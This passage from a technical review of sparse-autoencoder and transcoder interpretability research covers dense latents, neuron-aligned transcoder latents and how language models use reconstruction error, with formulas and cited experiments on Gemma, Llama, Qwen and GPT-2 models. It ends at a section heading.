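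Alphabet latents concern the first letter of the token the model is about to predict. They were dense only in the final layer, layer 25. There, 114 latents passed the test and 21 of them were dense, about a fifth of all dense latents in that layer. One fires on 16% of tokens, and of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 begin with R. A more specific latent, for tokens beginning with "br", fires on only 0.6% of tokens.

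Many dense latents in early layers are "meaningful-word" latents, which respond to whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb rather than a word like "the" or "in". This distinction predicted their firing with an AUC of about 0.8 on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English. That is well above chance, but it leaves much of their firing unexplained.

At each layer, one pair of **principal-component latents** reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance. An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, had described dense latents in general as aligned with the main directions of variance. Sun and colleagues found that this was only partly true, because the other dense latents did not lie mainly in even the top five directions. They could not easily interpret the pair that did align.

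### More than half remain unexplained

Sun and colleagues report that they explained less than half of the dense latents. Layer 25 is better understood than most layers, because the nullspace and alphabet classes alone cover up to 60% of its dense latents. Passing a test is also a modest standard, since a rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks.

Some of the unexplained latents may be mixtures of several dense signals. Giving each sparse feature its own latent reduces the number of active latents. When only one of two features is present, its own latent can represent it alone, whereas two latents that each mix both features would have to fire together. This advantage disappears when both signals are present on every token, because the dictionary needs two active latents either way, and any two perpendicular directions in the same plane can reconstruct both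 signals exactly.

A latent that mixes several signals could easily fail all the tests. If its direction combined seven uncorrelated signals equally, its correlation with each would be about $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 0.38, so it would fall just below the cut-off even if one of the signals were position. Sun and colleagues mention a milder case of this problem, in which latents that track full stops were hard to tell apart from latents that track newlines.

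### One direction, many equally good dictionaries

Delisle and Tan show that even a signal along a single direction can be ambiguous. Their example is massive activations, which are very large values that lie mostly along one dominant direction. Early MLP layers produce these values, and the affected tokens act as attention sinks, positions that attract attention largely regardless of the text.

Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-2 both depend heavily on this signal. When Delisle and Tan replaced the component along the dominant direction with its average, prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats per token in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2. Using a separate average for each token position left GPT-2's loss almost unchanged, so its signal carries almost no information the model needs beyond position.

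Suppose the signal is $(10, 0, 0)$. Here are three exact reconstructions:

| Decoder directions | Activations | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 8.33 each | 16.7 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 8.33 each | 16.7 |

In the last two rows, the parts outside the dominant direction cancel, so TopK does not favour any row over the others. A latent from the second row has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with one from the third, so two training runs could represent the same signal with latents that look unrelated. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many exact solutions exist, and that the active latents of two solutions can be arbitrarily close to perpendicular.

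Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders from different random starting points on ten language models, and counted a latent as recurring if the other dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 latents that were partly aligned with the dominant direction. At most 2.6% of these recurred, compared with about half to two thirds of all latents. The few latents that pointed almost exactly along the dominant direction recurred every time, but five of the ten dictionaries had no such latents.

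The partly aligned latents can look especially important because researchers often rank latents by how much removing each one from the reconstruction raises the model's loss. In five of the models, an average of 43 to 48 of the 50 highest-ranked latents did not recur. This ranking is misleading because removing a latent can add an error to the reconstruction. For example, removing one latent from the second row of the table leaves $(5, \pm 6.67, 0)$, which has a large component absent from the original signal. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss.

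Delisle and Tan didn't sort latents by firing frequency, but their counts suggest that the latents at least partly aligned with the dominant direction fire on average on about 5% of tokens in GPT-2 and about a quarter of tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B. Many of those in Qwen would therefore count as dense. A claim about what one such latent represents may hold for only one training run, even though the signal is real and the model depends on it.

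The results for Gemma 2 2B are less vulnerable to this problem. Its dominant direction holds a smaller share of the variance, and 87% of the 50 highest-ranked latents recurred. The dictionary also had two latents closely aligned with the dominant direction, which fits the single pair that Sun and colleagues found. But their detailed interpretation covers only this model, with one width and sparsity level per layer, so it may not apply to models with stronger massive activations.

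Training can also make latents reproducible across runs without making the division of the signal among them less arbitrary. Adding a penalty on the sum of activations to the GPT-2 autoencoders raised recurrence among the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. But the number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction also rose, from 65 to 1,307, so the signal was still not confined to a single latent.

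### Penalising dense latents

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents by changing the sparsity penalty. If latent $i$ fires on a share $f_i$ of tokens, their penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

The first term is the usual $L_0$ penalty. The second term matters mainly for latents that fire more often than the chosen frequency $f_0$. With $f_0 = 0.1$, the two terms add up to 0.4 × 5 = 2 for a latent that fires on 40% of tokens. They add up to only 0.8 for four latents that each fire on a different 10% of tokens, although together these four add the same amount to $L_0$ as the single latent.

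They trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated latents that fired on more than about 10% of tokens and only slightly raised the reconstruction error at a given $L_0$. When they gave frequently firing latents more weight in the average, interpretability tended to be better than with standard JumpReLU autoencoders.

This doesn't show that the dense latents were artefacts because, as the example suggests, a dictionary can lower the penalty by splitting one dense latent into several that fire less often, even if together they represent the same signal. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility. In the online discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a commenter objected that dense latents might be the axes of a real dense subspace, in which case splitting them would take the dictionary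 further from the model's own features. The researchers agreed that this was plausible and described the method as an idea for others to try, not a proven improvement.

Google DeepMind nevertheless used a frequency penalty in its next large release, a set of autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the penalty prevented high-frequency latents from forming in all of these dictionaries, including the cross-layer transcoders. The absence of dense latents is therefore not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense signals in its residual stream or MLP outputs.

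Standard training can also hide frequent features. The release notes *a bunch of matryoshka saes* explain that ordinary autoencoders tend to break up latents for general concepts such as parts of speech. A latent for nouns may stay off when a latent for a particular noun fires, an effect called feature absorption. So the number of dense latents in a dictionary is a poor measure of how many dense signals the model has.

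It is also unclear how far the taxonomy applies to transcoders, since Sun and colleagues studied only the residual stream. A position signal in the residual stream could come from attention or from the token's initial vector, and a transcoder would need a latent for that signal only if it affected the MLP output. But some MLP layers write strong signals along one direction. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from one early MLP layer's output in Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 10.1. A transcoder for that layer would have to reproduce this signal accurately.

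### What dense latents imply about the error

Dense latents support the idea that residual-stream activations have a dense component. But they are part of the reconstruction, so they don't measure how much dense structure remains in the error. They represent dense signals that are strong and lie along few directions, because a dictionary can capture these within its sparsity limit.

Dense latents make up a noticeable share of the latents active on each token. The 21 dense alphabet latents at layer 25 were about a fifth of the dense latents there, which implies roughly 105 in total. Since each fires on more than 10% of tokens, they account for at least ten active latents per token on average. The Gemma Scope autoencoders of the same width that Delisle and Tan tested at other layers had between 38 and 82 active latents per token, counting both dense and sparse ones.

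A dense or very large signal can increase the error elsewhere by taking up active latents. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least partly aligned with the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan trained new autoencoders without this direction, then added its exact value back. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models they compared.

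When Sun and colleagues retrained autoencoders with the dense subspace removed, hardly any dense latents appeared, although the autoencoders could have used the freed latents for the next strongest dense directions. Any other dense signals at that layer were probably either too weak along each direction to be worth a latent or divided among latents that fire less often. Sun and colleagues reported how often the new latents fired but not how much error remained, so the experiment can't distinguish a large, thinly spread dense component from none at all.

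## Is MLP computation itself spread over many small contributions?

On a typical token, the most active neurons in an MLP layer account for only a small part of the variance in its output, so the computation is spread out in that sense. It is less clear that the weak contributions matter. With a learned linear correction, a few dozen neurons per layer reproduce a model's predictions better than transcoders do, even though the neurons reconstruct the layer's output less accurately.

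### How much of the output comes from the strongest neurons?

We can test the hypothesis by splitting a layer's output on each token into the contributions of its $k$ most active neurons, $s$, and those of all the others, $r$:

$$y = \underbrace{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} a_i\, d_i}_{s} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i \,\notin\, \text{top } k} a_i\, d_i}_{r}$$

If a few neurons accounted for nearly all of the layer's computation, $s$ would be close to $y$, lead to almost the same predictions, and change in almost the same way when the input changes slightly. A layer could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

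Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how close $s$ is to $y$ for $k = 10$. In layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 9,216 neurons, the top ten neurons explained 16% of the output's variance. In layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 neurons, they explained 24%. Autoencoders trained on the same MLP outputs explained 70% for Gemma and 59% for Llama, and a transcoder for the Gemma layer explained 64%.

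These shares are small, but much larger than an even spread would give. By Gribonval and colleagues' formula, the ten largest of 9,216 independent Gaussian values hold about 1.4% of the energy, and the ten largest of 9,216 independent Laplace values hold about 3.4%. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes perpendicular output directions, and 9,216 directions can't all be perpendicular in 2,304 dimensions. Ye and colleagues ranked neurons by signed activation, which leaves out neurons with large negative activations and may lower the shares.

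Overlapping directions also mean that variance doesn't simply add up over neurons:

$$\lVert y\rVert^2 = \lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2 + 2\,s\cdot r$$

Suppose the strong neurons add up to (10, 0) and thousands of weak ones to (−8, 0). The output is (2, 0), and keeping only the strong neurons leaves an error four times as long as the output. Something like this can happen in practice. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always returning the mean. They suspect that Gemma 3's extra normalisation step after each MLP layer causes this.

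### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

To compare predictions, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities $p$ and those of the model with replaced MLP layers, $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037.

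Without correction, pruned neurons had a high KL divergence on Gemma 3 4B. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added the learned linear correction described earlier, $\hat{y} = Ws + b$, the KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but their FVU stayed substantially higher. This pattern held across Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

The two measures can disagree because FVU measures the size of the reconstruction error, whether or not that error affects predictions. Suppose the output is (3, 4) and only the first number matters for the next token. Reconstructing it as (3, 0) gives a squared error equal to 64% of the output's squared length but leaves the prediction unchanged, while (2, 4) gives an error of only 4% but changes the prediction.

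FVU and KL divergence can also rank transcoders differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with 32 active latents at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Initializing the encoder directions from neurons instead of random vectors raised the FVU from 0.195 to 0.209 but lowered the KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16.

They conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture improves reconstruction without being relevant to the model's behaviour. The result is weaker evidence that the weak neurons are irrelevant, because the correction can restore part of what they contribute. If training minimised only the squared error, the best map would be

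$$W = I + \text{Cov}(r, s)\,\text{Cov}(s)^{-1}$$

This adds the best linear guess at the weak neurons' output to the strong neurons' output, and the constant $b$ restores the weak neurons' average. A low KL divergence therefore shows that predictions don't depend much on the part of $r$ that this guess misses. The comparison also favours neurons, because training the correction directly reduced the KL divergence, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe no similar adjustment for the transcoders.

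### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

A small set of neurons can also be enough to explain one specific behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They measured $m$, the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb form. To test a set of neurons $C$, they set all other MLP neurons to their average activations and computed

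$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the difference with every neuron at its average. If the full model's difference is 4, the baseline is 1 and the circuit gives 3.7, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, in which case the same ratio should be close to zero.

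About 200 neurons came close to ideal values on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each token position. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each position. When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of the MLP output vectors as units instead of neurons, they needed circuits about 100 times as large, so whether a computation looks sparse depends heavily on the units.

This test could miss a lot of diffuse computation. The sentences follow a few templates, so neurons that respond to general sentence structure have similar activations in every example, and setting them to their averages changes little. The metric also covers only the choice between singular and plural verb forms. The 200 neurons account for that choice, but many others may help the model predict that a verb comes next.

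The connections between neurons were less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, or about 100 per neuron, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, keeping neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total score of the top five candidate tokens. This left 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 of them with clear meanings, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. But this cut-off would exclude a thousand neurons with 0.1% each, even if their combined effect was large.

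### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

If strong neurons are already useful units, a transcoder might simply learn copies of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such neuron-aligned latents in 13 public transcoders. A gated neuron's activation is approximately $g\,u$ when its gate input $g$ is large, so its gradient is

$$\nabla a \approx u\,W_{\text{gate}} + g\,W_{\text{up}}$$

When $g$ and $u$ have similar sizes, this points along $W_{\text{up}} + W_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is positive and along $W_{\text{up}} - W_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is negative. They therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign of $u$. A latent counts as neuron-aligned if its encoder has a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with one of these directions and its decoder meets the same threshold with that neuron's output direction.

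Neuron-aligned latents are a minority of most dictionaries but fire much more often than other latents. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they made up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. They were usually less common in early layers. With enough latents, the transcoder represents nearly every neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of neurons had a latent with a closely matching decoder when the dictionary had 32,000 latents, and 93% did when it had 256,000.

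Arithmetic provides a test of whether these copies matter. Earlier research traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same part of the output space. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%.

Of these 87 latents, 63 closely matched the output direction of one of the neurons. Removing only those 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But if all these removals were equally strong, the 24 must offset much of the damage when only the 63 are removed, so latents can matter in combination even when removing them alone has no noticeable effect.

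### Comparing local derivatives

Matching an output doesn't guarantee matching the computation behind it. A layer's Jacobian $J$ is a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For a transcoder with a fixed set of active latents, it is a sum of products of decoder and encoder directions:

$$\hat{J} = \sum_{f \text{ active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{ij} J_{ij}\hat{J}_{ij}}{\lVert J\rVert\,\lVert \hat{J}\rVert}$$

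Alignment is 1 if the two matrices are the same up to scale and 0 if they are perpendicular. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an alignment of about 0.3 between the MLP layer and a transcoder. The neuron-aligned latents alone reached the same value, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05. The square of the alignment is the fraction of the squared size of $J$ that a matrix explains when optimally scaled, which is about 9% for the neuron-aligned latents and 0.25% for the others.

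A latent scores as well on this measure for capturing a large group of neurons as for copying one neuron with the same total effect. If a hundred neurons all read direction $e$ and each writes 0.1 along direction $d$, together they contribute $10\,d e^{\top}$ to the Jacobian, as one neuron of strength 10 would. The low score therefore suggests that most latents that match no neuron don't reproduce such groups either.

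The low alignment of the whole transcoder has another cause, the limit on rank that Paulo and colleagues pointed out. If $J$ has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the highest alignment possible with 50 active latents is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le 50} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

In the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, the strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, these neurons came most of the way to this ceiling. The ceiling must therefore be well below 1, which means these layers respond to small input changes along many more directions than a sparse dictionary can reproduce on one token.

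This is the clearest sign of diffuse computation, but it may overstate how much of it the model uses. A gated neuron can contribute to the Jacobian without contributing to the output. With the common SiLU gate, a neuron with $g = 0$ and $u = 2$ has an activation of zero, but that activation changes at a rate of 1 as $g$ changes. The Jacobian can therefore involve thousands of neurons on a token where only a few add much to the output. The Jacobian also gives equal weight to input directions along which real activations hardly vary, and training does little to make a transcoder match the MLP along those directions.

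### Latents that recur across training runs

If a latent represents something real in the layer, a second transcoder trained from a different random starting point should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with 64 active latents at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as recurring if the other transcoder had a latent with a similar encoder and decoder, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

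| Width | Recurring latents | Neuron-aligned latents | Both | Share of activations from recurring latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

A dictionary with about 30 times as many latents had only about twice as many that recurred across runs. At the largest width, 22,000 latents recurred, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron units (10,240 neurons with two signs each), but fewer than half of those latents were neuron-aligned. More than 86% of activations came from latents that didn't recur in the other run.

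Some of this instability may come from the training method. In a similar TopK transcoder, the encoders of latents that matched no neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions. Each run starts from different random directions, so latents that hardly move from them can't match across runs. The runs lasted 15,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't establish whether much longer training would make more latents converge.

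JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. Of about 262,000 latents, 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron-aligned. At least 54,000 recurring latents therefore match no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain this group, but its size is evidence against the view that neurons are the only stable structure a transcoder can find. Recurrence doesn't prove that the latents are real, though, since Delisle and Tan showed in residual-stream autoencoders that a change in the penalty can make arbitrary latents reproducible.

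### Combinations of a few neurons

Some latents that match no single neuron seem to combine a handful. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" to translate. At layer 22, the model activated one neuron that responds to words for both "red" and "transparent", one that responds to colours in general, and one that responds to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "red". A transcoder had two latents that responded specifically to "red". The output direction of one was approximately

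$$0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137}$$

where $n_i$ is the output direction of neuron $i$. The four-neuron combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the latent, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. For the other latent, the values were 0.78 and 0.58. Four neurons therefore account for 72% and 61% of the squared length of these two directions. The rest might be noise from training, or small contributions from many more neurons.

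Two-word phrases such as "public health" show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron distinguished a phrase from similar text with an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, while a probe using eight neurons reached 0.98 to 0.99. For three quarters of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder latent contained the phrase. Almost no neurons met the same test. Information about a phrase can be read from a small group of neurons, but a successful probe doesn't show that the model itself combines them.

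Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested transcoders whose latents are constrained to stay close to neurons. In one design, a latent can fire only if its assigned neuron is among the most active. This raised the FVU from 0.195 to 0.221 with 32 active latents. In another, an added loss pulls each latent's directions towards a combination of four neurons, and the FVU was 0.213. Transcoders with these restrictions can therefore still reconstruct much of what an ordinary transcoder does. But the added loss doesn't force an exact match, so latents can keep components from many other neurons. About a fifth of the variance also stays unexplained with or without the restrictions.

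At least one pattern did require dozens of neurons. Ten of the 24 poorly matched arithmetic latents fired on addition problems, and a regression could predict their activity across pairs of numbers only when it used all 28 addition neurons.

### A model with sparse MLP layers

*Sparse Transformer* uses a model whose MLP layers are sparse by construction, which makes it possible to measure how much error a transcoder makes when the MLPs do no diffuse computation. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active on a token. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories.

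A transcoder with the same width and the same number of active latents left a normalised squared error of 0.0094. Allowing it 16 active latents, twice the true number, reduced the error only to 0.0068, so a shortage of active latents explains little of the error. The transcoder had learned the wrong directions. On average, its closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with a neuron's true output direction, compared with 0.464 for an autoencoder on the MLP output.

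The error is small compared with those of transcoders for ordinary models. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an FVU of 0.166 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with 64 active latents. We can't attribute the whole difference to dense computation, because Gemma is a much larger model and handles far more varied text.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained ordinary dense MLPs to imitate the layer 17 MLP of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons. A copy of the same width reached an FVU of 0.023, so the imitation was imperfect even without a sparsity limit. A copy with 1,280 neurons reached 0.152. At layer 22, a transcoder with about 200 times as many units as this smaller copy, but only 32 active per token, had an FVU of 0.195. The layers differ, but this suggests that much of a transcoder's error comes from the limit on active latents rather than from having too few latents.

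A function that looks dense when described in neurons may still be sparse in other units. *Sparse Transformer* also describes a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons that was trained to imitate one of the sparse layers and did so with an error of 0.078. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense layer's average activity, after normalisation. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. The dense layer was approximating a sum of eight active units, but someone who saw only that layer could easily conclude that its computation was diffuse.

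### Do the weak contributions matter?

This evidence may mean that the many small contributions carry variance that hardly affects predictions. That would explain why a few dozen neurons per layer can give a lower KL divergence than transcoders despite a higher FVU, and it fits the small circuits for verb agreement. If so, a transcoder's error would matter less than its size suggests, and training to reduce it further could direct latents towards unimportant variance.

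Alternatively, the weak contributions may matter without either method capturing them. Pruned neurons performed badly before the correction, and the correction can restore the predictable part of what the weak neurons add. An average over ordinary text can also hide rare failures. For example, a KL divergence of 5 on one token in 10,000 raises the average by only 0.0005.

A set of neurons can reproduce a prediction without being the only part of the model that supports it. In one example from *Sparse Transformer*, three neurons were enough to give the word "mirror" 96% of its original probability. Setting those three to zero and keeping the rest still left 91% of the original probability, so the other neurons supported the prediction almost as well.

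Shabalin and Piotrowski don't decide between the two readings. They studied only strong activations, although they suspect that weak ones may be just as interpretable. They think many neurons firing together probably represent the features that match no single neuron, but they offer no way to understand diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

A more direct test would keep the strong neurons' output $s$ on each token and replace $r$ with its value on an unrelated token, without training any correction. If predictions hardly changed across a wide range of text, the weak contributions would be mostly irrelevant. If they changed a lot, we could restore $r$ one direction at a time to see how many directions per token are needed to recover the original predictions. A few would suggest sparse features spread over many neurons, while hundreds would suggest dense computation.

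## Does the model use what is in the error?

Language models depend on much of what residual-stream autoencoders leave in the error. Removing the error can destroy a behaviour, and swapping it between two prompts can push the model towards a different answer. It is less clear whether the useful part consists of features missing from the dictionary or of corrections to latents that fire at the wrong strength. There is much less evidence about errors in MLP layers.

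### Replacing activations with their reconstructions

To test whether the model uses what is in the error, we can replace an activation with its reconstruction and measure how much the model's predictions change. Any replacement changes them somewhat, so Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. On 2 million tokens, reconstructions from residual-stream autoencoders for GPT-2 small gave a KL divergence from the original predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as random points did, depending on the layer. For autoencoders on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

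Shrinkage didn't explain the gap. When Gurnee rescaled the original activation to the length of its reconstruction, the predictions hardly changed, so the harm came from the error's direction. Errors building up over many tokens didn't fully explain the gap either, because replacing a single token's activation still gave a ratio above two. The gap varied a lot between reconstructions, with many about as harmful as the average random point and others far worse.

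Gurnee concluded that the autoencoders make systematic mistakes, and that reducing the reconstruction error further may not make them more faithful to the model. A commenter on the post suggested a more favourable explanation, in which later layers read the activation along particular feature directions and ignore small values there to limit interference. A random error of length 5 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions has a typical component of only $5/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.18$ along any one direction, but an error of the same length that changes a single feature could easily have an effect. A dictionary with the right directions but slightly wrong strengths would then do more harm than random noise. Gurnee replied that reconstructions would in that case be consistently worse than random points, which the variation between tokens didn't support.

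### Why the baseline matters

Random points may simply be too mild a comparison. For a small change $\delta$ to the activation, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Gurnee considered a space of 1,000 dimensions in which the model mostly ignores 500. A random change puts half of its squared length into the ignored dimensions. A change of the same length that stays within the other 500 therefore has twice the effect, if the model is equally sensitive to all of them. By the same reasoning, the measured ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would require the errors to lie within about 45% to 22% of the dimensions.

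A fairer baseline would point in directions along which real activations vary. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, moved activations towards those from unrelated texts. This changed the predictions sooner than moving them towards random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They didn't test autoencoder errors, and their choice of direction turned out to have a flaw. Moving a share $\alpha$ of the way from activation $x$ to another activation $x'$ gives

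$$x + \alpha(x' - x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha x'$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$, every feature active only in the original has lost 30% of its strength. The model may be reacting to this loss rather than to anything in $x'$.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided the problem by using the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$, which leaves the original in place. Compared with these changes, the autoencoder errors no longer seemed unusually harmful. The two matched closely at layer 6 for autoencoders with different sparsity levels, but still differed considerably at other layers. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappears with the new baseline, which slightly overstates these results.

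The new baseline shows that an error can disturb the predictions about as much as adding a mixture of content from other texts, so the error can still do harm. The close match doesn't show that the error consists of features, because Lee and Heimersheim got almost the same results when they drew $x_1$ and $x_2$ from a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of real activations, and such vectors have no sparse structure.

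Lee and Heimersheim's baseline may also be too mild for some errors. If a dictionary omits a feature, replacing the activation with its reconstruction removes that feature. They found that directions that subtract the original activation do more harm than directions that don't, so an error made only of omitted features might do more harm than their baseline.

### Large errors with small effects

Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end autoencoders, which other researchers had trained to preserve GPT-2's predictions rather than its activations. These autoencoders make large reconstruction errors that hardly affect the predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched the error vectors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82.

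*ReSAE* (2026) describes a similar mismatch when autoencoders replace several layers at once. Its autoencoders learn only what remains of an activation after a linear prediction. In Pythia-1.4B, they explained less of the activations' variance than ordinary autoencoders but preserved the model's prediction loss better. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders at one site in Gemma 3 1B on three behaviours, including subject–verb agreement. FVU had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of how poorly the latents' effects, when combined, account for behaviour. Like the gap between KL divergence and FVU in MLP replacements, these results mean that we can't infer from an error's variance alone how much the model uses it.

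### Adding parts of the error back

Engels and colleagues tested whether linear and nonlinear error affect predictions differently. They replaced activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions, then added back one part of the error. If $L$ is the model's loss and $e_{\text{part}}$ is the part they added, the share of the damage it repairs is

$$\frac{L(\hat{x}) - L(\hat{x} + e_{\text{part}})}{L(\hat{x}) - L(x)}$$

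If the loss is 2.5 with the original activation, 2.7 with the reconstruction and 2.6 after adding one part of the error back, restoring that part has removed half of the increase in loss.

Adding back either part of the error repaired the damage roughly in proportion to that part's size, though linear error may have contributed slightly more. So neither part is likely to be mostly inert. If nonlinear error had no effect on the model's output, for example, adding back linear error alone would have repaired nearly all of the damage.

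The result says less about what nonlinear error contains. By the identity derived earlier, nonlinear error equals $Cx + c' - \hat{x}$, where $Cx + c'$ is the best linear prediction of the reconstruction. Adding it back gives

$$\hat{x} + e_{\text{nonlinear}} = Cx + c'$$

which is a linear function of the original activation. The reconstruction has cancelled out completely. The repair may therefore come from removing distortions that the dictionary introduced, rather than from restoring features that it had missed. The repair from linear error is equally ambiguous, since that part could contain absent features, a dense component or both. The averages over all text also can't show whether particular behaviours depend on one part more than the other.

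### Removing the error from a circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses the reconstruction error when handling subject–verb agreement. They trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of each layer. An activation is exactly its reconstruction plus the error, so they could treat both latents and errors as nodes in the model's computation. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

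To find the important nodes, they used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The effect of a node $a$ is the change in a metric $m$ when the node takes its value from the other prompt:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(x \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x)$$

Here $m$ measures the model's preference between the singular and plural verb. Marks and colleagues estimated this effect from gradients, kept the nodes with the largest effects and set the other nodes to their average values. Fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance.

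When they also removed the residual-stream error nodes, performance collapsed, and even large circuits couldn't fully recover it. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. But the errors couldn't produce the behaviour alone. Removing just a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance even with all the errors in place.

*RelP* (2025) reports the same contrast between residual-stream errors and other errors, using a different method for estimating effects. This is only a partial replication, because it used the same model and autoencoders. A project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, also found the contrast in Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope autoencoders.

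Removing the residual stream's error could do more damage because that error is larger, even if the model used both errors equally well, so the contrast doesn't mean that MLP errors are less useful for their size. As Gurnee pointed out, removing the residual stream's error affects the results of every layer so far. If the residual stream has a squared length of 100, one MLP output has a squared length of 4, and both have an FVU of 10%, the squared length of the error is 10 in the residual stream and 0.4 in the MLP output.

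### Restoring latents after removing the error

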